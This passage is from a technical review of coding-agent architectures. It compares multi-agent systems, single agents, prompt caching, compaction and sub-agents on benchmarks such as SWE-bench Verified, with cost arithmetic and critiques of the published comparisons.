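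PhoenixRepair cost $0.154 per issue on DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with $0.083 for SWE-agent. The extra spending comes to about $1.42 for each additional issue resolved, whereas SWE-agent cost $0.12 per resolved issue. The total is still surprisingly low given that the coding agent makes at least three attempts at every issue. An attempt must cost, on average, less than two-thirds of an ordinary SWE-agent run. Knowing where to edit may make the attempts shorter, but Jiang and colleagues don't break the cost down by agent.

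They also don't compare PhoenixRepair with SWE-agent run twice, which would cost slightly more. The Django example shows why repeated runs could fail, but not how often they do.

### A team with a manager

Benkovich and Valkov (2026) modelled *Agyn* on a software team and use it in their own development work. A manager agent gives each of the other agents its instructions, reads the result and decides which one works next. The other agents don't communicate directly. A researcher studies the code and writes a specification, and an engineer makes the change and opens a pull request. A reviewer then either asks for changes in comments on particular lines or approves the pull request, which ends the task.

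At first the manager sometimes waited for agents that had already finished, so Benkovich and Valkov required each agent to report when it was done. They also found that the extra data in GitHub's responses made the agents perform worse, especially during reviews, so they switched to a tool with shorter output.

Agyn resolved 72.2% of Verified, though the paper's results table has 72.4%, which is one more issue. The manager and researcher used GPT-5, while the engineer and reviewer used GPT-5-Codex, a version specialised for coding. Benkovich and Valkov list two single agents on GPT-5 for comparison, OpenHands at 71.8% and mini-SWE-agent at 65.0%. They give no costs and don't test the team with any of its roles removed.

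Benkovich writes in *Coding Agent Teams Outperform Solo Agents*, a blog post about the system, that the lead over mini-SWE-agent "comes purely from the team structure". The data don't support this, because the two systems also differ in their tools, instructions and one of their models, and the lead over OpenHands is only two issues out of 500. A reader asked in the comments what would happen if Agyn kept the review loop but dropped the separate roles, and that experiment is needed to test the claim.

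### Results side by side

The table gives one main result for each system. Percentages in different rows aren't comparable when the benchmarks or models differ. The last column gives the same paper's figures for a single agent on the same model.

| System | Order of work | What the patch writer receives | Model and result | Cost per task | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | Locate, repair, validate | The issue and the marked code | GPT-4o, 32.0% of Lite | $0.70 | SWE-agent, 18.3% at $2.53 |
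| PatchPilot | Reproduce, locate, repair, validate, refine | Marked and related code, then test results | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 53.6% of Verified | $0.99 | OpenHands, 53.0% at $2.19 |
| SGAgent | Locate, suggest, fix | Places, a summary and suggested repairs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 51.3% of Lite | $1.48 | OpenHands, 41.7% at about $1.30 |
| AgenticRepair | Three diagnoses in parallel, then repair | Three summaries | GPT-5.2, 73.3% of SEC-bench | Not reported | Smolagents, 44.7% |
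| PhoenixRepair | Locate, repair, select, analyse, repair again | One place, then advice from earlier attempts | DeepSeek-V3.2, 74.4% of Verified | $0.154 | SWE-agent, 69.4% at $0.083 |
| Agyn | The manager decides | A specification, then review comments | GPT-5 and GPT-5-Codex, 72.2% of Verified | Not reported | OpenHands on GPT-5, 71.8% |

Every system scores higher than the single agent in its row, but the margin ranges from 0.4 to 28.6 percentage points. On Verified, PatchPilot mainly saved money, matching OpenHands' score at less than half the cost.

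The choice of single agent makes a large difference. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison on DeepSeek-V3.2, SWE-agent resolved 69.4% of issues and mini-SWE-agent 61.0%, at almost the same cost. This 8.4-point gap is larger than PhoenixRepair's lead over SWE-agent. When Jiang and colleagues added their methods to mini-SWE-agent, its resolution rate rose to 65.2%, still below that of SWE-agent without them.

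The ranking has also changed with newer models. On GPT-4o, Agentless led SWE-agent by nearly 14 points on Lite. On the five newer models that Jiang and colleagues tested, it trailed SWE-agent by 1.6 to 3.0 points on Verified, though it beat mini-SWE-agent on three of the five. SGAgent's lead shrank too. With Claude 4 Sonnet, it resolved 60.7% of Lite, four points more than SWE-agent with the same model.

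### Why these comparisons are weak

Developers often copy the results of rival systems from leaderboards or other papers instead of running those systems themselves. In their PatchPilot paper, Li and colleagues list OpenHands at $2.14 per issue on Lite, while Zhang and colleagues list it at about $1.30 with the same model and nearly the same score. Whether SGAgent, at $1.48, is cheaper than OpenHands depends on which figure is used.

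Sometimes the copied results also come from an older model. Fu and colleagues compare AgenticRepair on GPT-5.2 with OpenHands on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and find that AgenticRepair leads by 41 points on the 200 flaws both attempted. The Smolagents agent on GPT-5.2 beat the same OpenHands result by 11 points without any special division of work.

The number of attempts also usually differs. Agentless chooses among 40 patches and PhoenixRepair makes at least three attempts, while the single agents generally submit the patch from one run. Raghavendra and colleagues' single agents gained 9 to 11 points from repeated runs and generated tests, which is more than the lead of PhoenixRepair, PatchPilot or Agyn in the table.

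Small differences between versions deserve little weight. PatchPilot's results on the same 45 issues varied by five from one run to another. Chance could easily explain why AgenticRepair made one to four fewer fixes with one diagnoser removed, and why PhoenixRepair made one fewer without its additional search agent.

Tuning is harder to detect. Benkovich and Valkov note that developers often adjust prompts and tools after seeing benchmark results. A system with several roles has more prompts, tools and limits to adjust than a minimal single agent, so tuning may raise its score more, and that score may drop on unfamiliar projects. Benkovich and Valkov present Agyn as an exception because they designed it for production work. But during the evaluation they told the agents to give less priority to automated checks unrelated to the issue, and they resumed some interrupted runs. Agyn's agents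 also had to install outdated software themselves for many of the projects, which put them at a disadvantage.

Published systems are also a selected group, because a developer whose sub-agents lose to a single agent has little reason to write a paper about them. Six systems that all beat a single agent are therefore weak evidence of how often dividing the work helps. Li and colleagues are unusually open about what failed while they developed PatchPilot. Summaries of the suspect functions helped GPT-4o but not stronger models, and fixed rules were worse than a model at judging test output. Generating several options for each step of a repair plan raised the cost considerably without resolving more issues.

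## Calculating what each design costs in tokens

Builders' published figures can't show whether shorter trajectories save money on their own. Simple arithmetic can isolate the effect of length, but it assumes each step adds the same amount of text, which isn't true of real runs, and it can't predict whether a patch will work.

### One long run

Suppose an agent starts with a prompt of b tokens, which holds its instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the issue. Each step then adds d tokens, made up of the model's own output and the observation that comes back. The model reads b tokens at step 1, b + d at step 2, and b + (T − 1)d at step T, the last one. Over the whole run it reads

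Tb + dT(T − 1)/2 tokens.

The first term grows in proportion to the number of steps. The second grows roughly with the square of that number, because a file the agent opens at step 5 goes back to the model at every later step. Doubling the number of steps in a long run therefore nearly quadruples its input.

For example, if b = 5,000, d = 1,500 and T = 60, the first term is 300,000 tokens and the second is 2,655,000, for a total of 2.96 million. The last prompt is the longest, so the peak context is 93,500 tokens. On average, the model processes each of those tokens about 32 times.

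### Three shorter runs

If k sub-agents share the T steps equally and start from prompts of the same size, the second term shrinks to dT(T − k)/2k, roughly 1/k of its original size. With three sub-agents taking 20 steps each, it falls from 2,655,000 tokens to 855,000.

Splitting the work also adds text. Suppose handoffs and special instructions lengthen each starting prompt from 5,000 tokens to 7,000, and the second and third sub-agents each need ten extra steps to read files that an earlier one has already read. The three sub-agents now take 20, 30 and 30 steps and read 425,000, 862,500 and 862,500 tokens. The total is 2.15 million, 27% less than the single agent reads. Their peak context is 50,500 tokens, 46% less than the single agent's.

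If input costs $4 per million tokens and output $20, and the model writes 300 tokens per step, the single agent costs $12.18 and the three sub-agents cost $9.08, about a quarter less. An orchestrator would reduce this saving, because it makes calls of its own and keeps the sub-agents' reports in its context.

### What prompt caching does to the saving

When a model processes a prompt, it computes values for each token that depend only on that token and the ones before it. The server can store these values and reuse them for the next prompt, up to the first token that differs. Many vendors charge about a tenth of the normal input price for the reused tokens. An agent that only adds to the end of its conversation can reuse nearly all of it at every step.

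With perfect caching, each token costs the full $4 rate the first time the model reads it and $0.40 per million after that.

| | Single agent | Three sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| New input | 93,500 tokens, $0.374 | 136,500 tokens, $0.546 |
| Cached input | 2,861,500 tokens, $1.145 | 2,013,500 tokens, $0.805 |
| Output | 18,000 tokens, $0.360 | 24,000 tokens, $0.480 |
| Total | $1.879 | $1.831 |

Caching cuts the single agent's bill by about 85% and the sub-agents' by about 80%, so the sub-agents' cost advantage falls from $3.10 to $0.05. Splitting the work saves money only on rereading old text, which caching has already made cheap. The extra prompts, file reading and output still cost full price. In the example, the sub-agents save $0.34 on cached input but spend $0.29 more on everything else.

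Small price changes can reverse the result. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store text in a five-minute cache, and that surcharge alone would shrink the cost difference to less than a cent. Its cached input now costs 5% of the normal price on Claude Opus 5.5 and 2.5% on Claude Fable 5.2. With the example's other prices unchanged, three sub-agents would cost 9% more than one agent at the 5% rate and 20% more at the 2.5% rate. The two designs would cost the same at about 8.6%.

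Sharing the cached start of a prompt can make sub-agents slightly cheaper. *ContextPipe* (2026) describes a parent agent and sub-agent that reuse the same stored instructions, tool descriptions and project text. In the example, sharing the first 5,000 tokens would save less than four cents. Specialised sub-agents may not save even that much, because different instructions or tools at the start of the prompt prevent a cache match.

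### How much re-reading division can afford

The choice of twenty extra steps was arbitrary, and the comparison depends heavily on it. The table below shows the comparison for different numbers of extra steps, still split evenly between the second and third sub-agents.

| Extra steps | Cost without caching | Cost with perfect caching | Peak context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5.46 | $1.25 | 35,500 |
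| 10 | $7.12 | $1.53 | 43,000 |
| 20 | $9.08 | $1.83 | 50,500 |
| 30 | $11.34 | $2.17 | 58,000 |
| 40 | $13.90 | $2.53 | 65,500 |
| Single agent | $12.18 | $1.88 | 93,500 |

Sub-agents remain cheaper with up to 33 extra steps without caching, but only up to 21 with it, or about a third of the steps in the original job. If good handoffs made all re-reading unnecessary, splitting the job would cut the cost by a third even with caching.

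The cost comparison also depends on the length of the task. Suppose re-reading always adds a third to the number of steps and caching is perfect. The three sub-agents would then cost about 16% more than a single agent on a job that takes the single agent 30 steps, and about 17% less on a job that takes it 120. On these assumptions, splitting up the work makes little financial sense for a small bug, but more for a large task.

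Splitting the work can also save money if a cheaper model does some of it. If the 20-step sub-agent did the searching on a model at a fifth of the price, the example's total would fall from $1.83 to about $1.50. *Delegent* (2026) describes a system in which a frontier model delegates to the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B. On three sets of coding tasks, the frontier model resolved at least as many tasks as it did alone, at between a third and a half of the cost. On one set, DeepSWE, it cost $0.70 per task, compared with $2.11 for a single agent that also used caching. These figures cover only the frontier model; the small model ran on local hardware.

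### Checking the example against real runs

The example's assumptions are fairly realistic. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code or Codex. When the context grew, it grew by about 1,700 to 1,800 tokens per step on average, and the median output was 214 tokens. The cache supplied 95.7% of input tokens, compared with 96.8% for the single agent in the example. Cached input made up 59.5% of the cost of the real sessions, compared with 61% in the example.

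New input made up a larger share of the real bill, at 29% compared with 20%. Real caches expire, mostly while a user is reading or typing, and the agent's whole history is then billed at full price again. An orchestrator that waits more than five minutes for a slow sub-agent could lose its cache in the same way.

The 2,000-token handoff is also close to practice. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (Rong He, 2026) reports that, across 2,546 delegations, the sub-agent received an average of 2,640 characters of instructions and returned 5,054 characters, which is roughly 1,900 tokens in total.

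The squared term fits less well. Across 6,567 Claude Code and Codex sessions, Rong He found that doubling the number of rounds multiplied the input by about 2.6, not four. Rong He attributes this to compaction, but compaction is probably only part of the explanation, since Zhu and colleagues found it in fewer than one session in ten. The starting prompt also slows this growth when a session is short. In the formula above, going from 10 steps to 20 multiplies the input by only 3.3. If the measured relation held for the parts of a divided run, three equal parts would together read about 65% as much as one long run, before counting any extra steps, whereas a pure square would give 33%. The example may therefore overstate how much division reduces input.

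Rong He also built a cost model that accounts for the information lost when a sub-agent summarises its work. At equal spending, an orchestrator with sub-agents delivered more findings (such as one file read or one test result) than a single agent only when the task required at least about 400. The median session had 22 tool results in Claude Code and 40 in Codex. The estimate of what summaries lose comes from agents doing web research, so the threshold for coding could be quite different.

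Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models in OpenHands four times on each task in SWE-bench Verified. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they broke down token use and cost by phase, such as exploring the code, fixing it and checking the fix. Cached input was the largest item in every phase, in both tokens and dollars. In one run that they traced step by step, the cost of cached input rose steadily, as the formula predicts. Sudden jumps in cost came from steps that added a lot of new text, such as opening a file or running tests. The constant d is therefore an average, and one very long test log can add more text than several ordinary steps.

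In their results, the most expensive of the four runs on a task cost on average about twice as much as the cheapest, with the same model and agent. Because runs vary this much, a test of dividing work among sub-agents would need many runs to detect a saving of a few per cent. The choice of model also made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5, almost twice the gap between the two designs in the example.

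When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs on each task by cost, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. The more expensive runs viewed and edited the same files more often. This suggests that a single agent also re-reads files that are already in its context, so some of the re-reading that the example attributes to splitting the work could happen anyway.

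*Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) studied ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code and found that the main conversation's log recorded only the last call each sub-agent made. For 106 delegations, that log showed 6.0 million tokens, while the sub-agents' own logs showed 59.8 million. A comparison based on the main log would greatly understate the tokens that delegation uses.

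### Tests of adding and removing context

The arithmetic above treats the number of steps as given, but an agent may change its behaviour when its context changes. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, tested this in more than 20,000 runs of open models. They priced every run as

U + cC + pO,

where U, C and O are the uncached input, cached input and output tokens, and c and p are the prices of cached input and output relative to uncached input. They applied several values of c to the same recorded runs, which shows how much a result depends on the price list.

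A long handoff can cost more than the searching it prevents, because the receiver pays for it again at every step. In one set of experiments, researchers gave the agent up to about 14,000 tokens of relevant code before it started, then replaced that code with a short index later in the run. In the main experiments, the agent ran 18% to 34% fewer read and search commands, but the runs cost 33% to 42% more with cached input priced at a tenth of the normal rate. The share of tasks resolved did not measurably change. A package of about 1,200 tokens with only the three most likely functions had little effect on cost, which ranged from 12% lower to 5% higher.

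Another experiment divided the work between two agents. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, searched the repository for up to 15 commands and passed on one to five locations with a short note. The system added the code at those locations and gave everything to the larger Qwen3.6-27B, which wrote the fix. The larger model made about six fewer read and search commands, and its own cost fell by 20%. Adding the full cost of the search made the total 15% higher than for the larger model alone. When the researchers priced the smaller model's tokens in proportion to its size, at a third of the larger model's rate, the total was 8% lower than for the larger model alone, a difference that chance could explain.

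Only 57% of the handoffs included a function that the real fix changed. On the 25 tasks where the handoff included no such function, the larger model was less likely to edit the right function than when it worked alone. Yang, Dong and colleagues did not run the hidden tests on this experiment's patches, so the results don't show how many bugs the pair fixed.

Deleting old text from a single agent's context is the main alternative to division, and caching affects it even more. If an agent deletes B tokens with R calls still to come, it saves cB on each call. But the deletion changes the prompt, so the agent must pay the full price again for the S tokens that follow the gap. Deleting pays only when

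RcB > (1 − c)S.

When cached input costs a tenth as much as uncached input, removing 1,000 tokens followed by 5,000 others saves money only if more than 45 calls remain. One common method hides all but the latest ten observations, which breaks the cache at almost every step. On 201 tasks, it cut costs by 19% and 25% for two models when cached input had no discount, but raised them by 116% and 87% with the 90% discount.

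Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026) found the same reversal in *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, using the same price ratio as the example above. They tried various ways of deleting old text from two agents' context, waiting two turns before each deletion. Deletion lowered the estimated cost in 26 of 42 tests when all input had one price, but never when they accounted for caching, partly because the agents fetched deleted material again.

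Sub-agents avoid this penalty. An orchestrator adds each report to the end of its conversation and leaves the earlier text unchanged, so its cache stays valid and doesn't have to be rebuilt. Building a new cache for the sub-agent still costs money.

### Tokens, peak context, money and time

In the example, three sub-agents read fewer tokens than a single agent and have a much lower peak context, but they take more steps and cost almost the same, so comparing the two designs requires more than one measure.

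Using fewer tokens can cost more if a smaller share of them comes from the cache. In one comparison, *ContextPipe* reports 30% fewer prompt tokens, but the share served from the cache fell from 95.3% to 86.2%. If cached input costs a tenth of the normal price, the input bill would rise by about 10%.

Peak context affects cost when a vendor charges higher rates for long prompts. According to eesel AI's *OpenAI API pricing in 2026*, OpenAI charges twice the normal rate for all input and 1.5 times the normal rate for output when a GPT-5.6 Sol prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. The single agent in the example would reach that threshold after about 180 steps. From then on, dividing the work could save money even if it saved no tokens, by keeping every prompt below the threshold.

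Elapsed time depends mostly on how many steps must happen one after another. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the model took an average of 11.5 seconds per step and running tools took another 16.8. At that rate, the single agent's 60 steps would take about 28 minutes and the sub-agents' 80 steps about 38. If the second and third sub-agents could work at the same time, only 50 steps would have to run in sequence, taking about 24 minutes and using the same number of tokens. These times are rough because a few very slow commands account for much of the average.

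*Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a system that starts all its sub-agents at once, so the wait depends on the slowest one, not on how many there are. The main source of repeated token use is that every sub-agent reads the same shared text, though the paper does not give exact measurements of tokens or time.

Context length has a smaller effect on speed. Zhu and colleagues found that Codex's median speed fell from about 43 output tokens per second with short contexts to about 29 with contexts near 185,000 tokens. Sub-agents with short contexts may therefore write faster, but each one starts with a delay. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *SmoothAgent* that moving work into a separate context forces the server to process a new prompt before the model can answer.

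## Experiments on long contexts and ways to shorten them

Long runs cost more, and Arora and colleagues also expected them to fix fewer bugs because old material in the context would distract the model. If they are right, a shorter context should raise the resolution rate. Sub-agents are one way to shorten the context, but removing old text from a single agent's context is usually simpler.

### Whether long contexts do harm

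*CORVUS* (2026) cites studies of language models in general, in which models made poor use of information in the middle of a long prompt and did worse on longer inputs even when they had retrieved everything they needed. A coding agent's situation is somewhat different from that of a model answering questions about a long text, because the agent can reopen a file when it is unsure.

Raju and colleagues looked for the effect in bug fixing. They ran the small model GPT-5-nano in mini-SWE-agent on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and it resolved 31% of them. Whole conversations mostly stayed under 20,000 to 30,000 tokens. They then gave the model one 64,000-token prompt per task and asked for a patch in a single answer. A search program filled the prompt with code from the repository, and they added every file that the real fix changes, so the model always had the code it needed. GPT-5-nano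 resolved none of the tasks this way. Qwen3-Coder-30B, which they tried only with the long prompt, resolved 7%.

The two conditions differed in more than length. With the single prompt, the model couldn't run code or correct a mistake. It also had to write the patch in a strict format, and many patches had wrong line numbers or named files that didn't exist. GPT-4 Turbo had already shown a similar gap between single answers and agent runs on SWE-bench Lite. A fairer test of length would add single prompts containing only the needed files. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that a large context window can't replace an agent's tools, but not that an agent's own history harms its performance.

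Some agents build up much longer histories than these. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Coder-Next averaged 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem on SWE-rebench, another collection of real issues. If that total counts the whole prompt at every call, the average prompt was about 52,000 tokens. *SWE-Pruner* (2026) describes a Django issue on which an agent that kept its full history ran out of budget after 164 steps. Its longest prompt was 87,790 tokens. A version that filtered irrelevant lines out of files as it read them fixed the bug in 56 steps, and its longest prompt was 38,226 tokens. However, this is only one pair of runs, and the same agent can vary a great deal between runs.

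### Removing old text from a single agent's context

The simplest way to shorten a context is to hide old observations, as SWE-agent does, while keeping the model's reasoning and actions. Compaction can use either fixed rules or a summary written by a model. Deletion removes selected or random parts and may leave a note in their place.

*The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of shortening SWE-agent's context on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. One hid all but the last ten observations. The other had a model summarise 21 turns at a time and kept the last ten turns in full. Observations made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn, so hiding the older ones removed most of the old text.

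| Model | Full history | Old observations hidden | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

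The figures are the share of tasks resolved and the cost per task. The only statistically significant changes were the two losses for Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking. Lindenbauer and colleagues conclude that more context becomes harmful beyond a certain point, citing the rows where a shorter context did better, but none of those gains was significant. Summaries were no better than hiding, despite the extra model calls.

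With prompt caching, even the savings are doubtful, since Yang, Dong and colleagues found that hiding observations in this way can raise costs.

Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues tested deletion more systematically, in 9,400 runs of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 100 Verified tasks. They used mini-SWE-agent and Trae agent, which has its own file viewer and editor. Depending on the setting, they randomly deleted between 25% and 100% of the model's reasoning, the tool output, or both. With nothing deleted, the two agents solved 72.6 and 74.6 tasks on average.

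When random deletion left the latest two turns intact, the number of tasks solved did not change significantly in 37 of 42 comparisons and fell in the other five. If old text were a serious distraction, removing it might have helped in some comparisons, although random deletion also removes text that the agent needs.

The agents hardly seemed to need their old reasoning. They solved 74 and 72 tasks when all of it was deleted after two turns. They relied more on tool output. When all of that was deleted after two turns, they solved 69 and 70 tasks, but the median run grew by 19% for mini-SWE-agent and 73% for Trae agent. Much of the extra work was rereading. When the researchers deleted only some outputs, the agents went back to the deleted file views 1.5 to five times as often as to those they still had.

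Deleting output before the model had seen it hurt performance far more. Trae agent solved no tasks when it saw no tool output. When random words were missing from the output, it sometimes mistook the gaps for damage to the repository and tried to repair them. Mini-SWE-agent still solved 14 tasks without seeing any output, so the model may have memorised some of the fixes.

Coding agents may tolerate losing history because much of their progress is saved in files. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) makes this point by comparing coding with web search, where the evidence an agent gathers exists mainly in its context.

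### Compacting less often

Compaction can save money even with caching if it happens rarely. *CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the context untouched until it reaches a set limit, then shortens it all at once. The scaffold keeps the instructions, the task and the latest turns. It shortens older turns by dropping any tool result longer than 500 characters, cutting each piece of reasoning to 300 characters, and reducing each tool call to its name and main arguments, which let the agent repeat the call if it needs the result. At the next compaction, it discards the previous shortened block instead of shortening it again.

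Two possible problems with summaries motivate the method. A model that reads a mostly correct summary may treat it as sufficient and not go back to the files, and each summary of a summary can lose more detail.

On SWE-bench Verified, Kimi K2.6 in mini-SWE-agent resolved 73.9% of tasks with its full context window, 73.3% with a limit of 32,000 tokens and 71.9% with a limit of 16,000. The cost per task changed little, from $0.19 to $0.17. With a limit of 8,000, the resolution rate fell to 67.6%.

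The savings were larger on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents. Kimi K2.6 solved 59.2% for $0.40 per task with its full window and 61.4% for $0.19 with a 16,000-token limit. GLM 5.1's score rose from 49.8% to 54.3% while its cost halved. These are the best signs in any of the studies that dropping old text can improve results, but the gains are about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

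Compaction saves money by reducing spending on cached input. In a breakdown for GLM 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, compaction at 16,000 tokens cut this spending by $0.34 per task and added $0.06 for new input and output. Cached input for that model cost about a fifth of the normal price. A steeper discount would reduce the saving.

*Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* argues that compacting at a fixed limit, when the window is nearly full, leaves the model working with stale text for many steps, while compacting at regular intervals can interrupt it in the middle of a subtask. Training may help. *Context as a Tool* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained to condense its own history. It kept its context at about 35,000 tokens and resolved 57.6% of Verified, well ahead of agents trained on the same amount of data to keep everything or to compact at a fixed limit.

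### How much the size of the window matters

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built one scaffold and ran four models in it with context windows of 32,000, 64,000, 96,000 and 128,000 tokens. They tested five ways of handling the context. In the first, the agent kept everything and the run ended with an error when the window was full. The second hid old tool output, the third hid it but let the agent recall it, and the fourth summarised old turns. The fifth hid old tool output first and summarised only if the context was still too long.

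The table shows the share of Verified tasks resolved and the cost per task for the two strongest models, with no management and with the combined method.

| Window | Nemotron-3 550B, none | Nemotron-3 550B, combined | Mistral Medium 3.5, none | Mistral Medium 3.5, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 6.4%, $0.26 | 55.6%, $1.45 | 12.6%, $0.87 | 63.8%, $2.04 |
| 64,000 | 29.4%, $0.97 | 63.4%, $1.78 | 52.8%, $2.47 | 66.0%, $2.48 |
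| 96,000 | 51.0%, $1.60 | 66.8%, $1.97 | 66.2%, $3.01 | 68.6%, $2.85 |
| 128,000 | 59.8%, $2.08 | 65.8%, $2.33 | 67.4%, $3.27 | 68.6%, $3.14 |

Averaged over all four models and all four methods, managing the context added 35.7 percentage points with the smallest window and 2.7 with the largest. The share of unmanaged runs that overflowed fell from 78.7% to 8.7% over the same range. Fan and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes mostly from letting runs continue when they would otherwise have been cut off. In the trajectories they analysed, the managed agents went through much the same phases of work but got further, which supports this conclusion. The costs at the top of the table are low because runs were cut off early.

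With the combined method, both models in the table did worse with a small window than with a large one. They should have done better if long contexts were harmful. Mistral did do better with the smallest window on Terminal-Bench 2.1, solving 42.7% of tasks compared with 37.1% with the largest, but the difference is five tasks out of 89. Each setting had only one run per task.

Using one of the four methods mattered much more than which one the agents used. All four gave similar resolution rates. The combined method had the lowest average cost at every window size, though Fan and colleagues list only one input price, so they may not have allowed for caching. The agents hardly used the recall tool, and having it didn't improve their results. They never called it in 36 of the 64 settings that offered it.

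Very long jobs fill even a large context window. Nguyen and colleagues used KernelBench, in which the agent tries to speed up code for graphics processors and can keep improving it until its budget runs out. Without compaction, 98% of Kimi K2.7's runs filled a window of 256,000 tokens before reaching 200 steps, and its programs were 1.30 times as fast as the starting versions. With compaction at 128,000 tokens, its programs were 2.23 times as fast after 200 steps and 3.58 times as fast after 400. Ordinary summaries did nearly as well, making the programs 3.47 times as fast at about the same cost.

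### Three designs on chains of bugs

Unlike the experiments described so far, *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) includes sub-agents. It compares them with a plain agent and a summarising agent on tasks that should put more strain on the context. The tasks are 100 chains of real bugs, 304 bugs in all, from 54 Python projects. Nearly every chain has three bugs, ordered by date, whose fixes touch some of the same code.

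All three designs use the same scaffold, a variant of SWE-agent.

- The plain agent keeps its full history.
- The summarising agent replaces older messages with a summary once its context passes 50,000 tokens, and keeps the latest 50 messages.
- The agent with sub-agents has one that views files and one that edits them. It describes a change in ordinary language, and the editing sub-agent, typically a smaller model, writes the code. File contents and code changes therefore stay out of the main context.

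Each design ran on the chains under three conditions. In the first, the repository already contained the developers' own fixes for the earlier bugs. In the second, the agent built on its own earlier patches but started a new conversation for each bug. In the third, it built on its own patches and kept the same conversation throughout. The table averages the results over seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

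| Measure | Plain agent | Summarising agent | Agent with sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed, developers' earlier fixes in place | 61.3% | 62.4% | 53.2% |
| Bugs fixed, own patches, new conversation | 40.8% | 37.6% | 31.2% |
| Bugs fixed, own patches, conversation kept | 39.5% | 38.6% | 32.7% |
| Whole chains fixed, own patches, new conversation | 17.0% | 18.7% | 15.1% |
| Peak context, new conversation | 48,100 tokens | 41,800 tokens | 42,600 tokens |
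| Peak context, conversation kept | 63,600 tokens | 48,400 tokens | 53,000 tokens |
| Cost per chain, own patches, new conversation | $1.87 | $2.00 | $2.61 |

The sub-agents lowered the peak context by 11% when the agent started a new conversation and by 17% when it kept the old one. Summaries lowered it more in both cases. The agent with sub-agents also fixed fewer bugs and cost about 40% more on average, although the difference in cost varied widely by model. Using sub-agents saved a dollar per chain with GPT-5.5 but raised the cost with Claude Opus 4.5 from $1.50 to $5.20.

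Weaker models account for much of the loss. With the developers' fixes in place, sub-agents lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score from 61.8% to 36.2% and GPT-5.4-nano's from 64.8% to 37.8%. No errors had built up in this setting, so the division of work itself must be the problem, perhaps because of how these models describe an edit or how the editor carries it out. The other five models averaged about 60% with or without sub-agents. When they had to build on their own patches, sub-agents lowered their average by about five points with a new conversation and barely changed it when they kept the old one, where contexts were longest.

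Jin and colleagues conclude that keeping the raw history is more robust than summarising it or passing edits through another model, because both alternatives lose information. The evidence against summaries is weak. With a new conversation, the plain agent's average peak context length was below the limit that triggers a summary, so the two designs must have behaved identically in many runs. The summarising agent also fixed slightly more whole chains. The task selection may also favour the plain agent, since the researchers kept only chains on which a plain agent with another model, Qwen3.7-Max, could fix more than half of the bugs.

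Most failures in a chain have little to do with context. On the third bug, the plain agent's success rate fell to 27.7% when it built on its own patches, and the rate for the agent with sub-agents was 17.5%. For the plain agent, the researchers traced 48% of the failures on later bugs to earlier patches, usually because a patch had left something out. Changing how the conversation is handled cannot supply that missing code. In one chain, DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to the second bug with a script that reproduced it but did not fix it. The model's fix for the third bug works when the second has been properly repaired, but it failed here.

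Keeping the conversation also left the plain agent's success almost unchanged, though it raised peak context by about a third. This is consistent with *SWE Context Bench* (2026), which reports that material from earlier tasks helps only when it is compact and well chosen. The result also suggests that an extra 15,000 tokens of history does little harm to most models. However, Claude Opus 4.5, which has the smallest context window of the seven, dropped from 43.0% to 37.5%.

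The exact figures need some caution because two sets of results conflict if they describe the same runs. The main results show an average drop of 22 points when agents build on their own patches, but an appendix that breaks the results down by the source of the bugs shows drops of only 2 to 11 points.

### What sub-agents add to cheaper methods

A sub-agent keeps bulky text out of the main context from the start, whereas hiding and compaction remove it after it has entered, so the main agent keeps its cache and everything it has already read. Nguyen and colleagues say that sub-agents preserve both the detail and the full history of a run, which their own method gives up.

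For bug fixing, that advantage seems to matter little. Agents rarely asked for hidden output when Fan and colleagues let them recall it, and they can reread a file whenever they need it. A model with a window of 128,000 tokens or more can finish most such tasks without filling it. A smaller window or a much longer job needs context management, but hiding old output and compacting the history already prevent overflow. Adding sub-agents could hurt weak models most, judging by the two small GPT models in ChainSWE.

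None of these experiments tested sub-agents when context space was short, which is when they might do better than compaction. ChainSWE's contexts peaked at around 50,000 to 60,000 tokens in models with windows of 200,000 to a million, so the sub-agents had no shortage to relieve. Fan and colleagues did create a shortage but ran only single agents.

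## Experiments that hold the model fixed on bug fixes and short tasks

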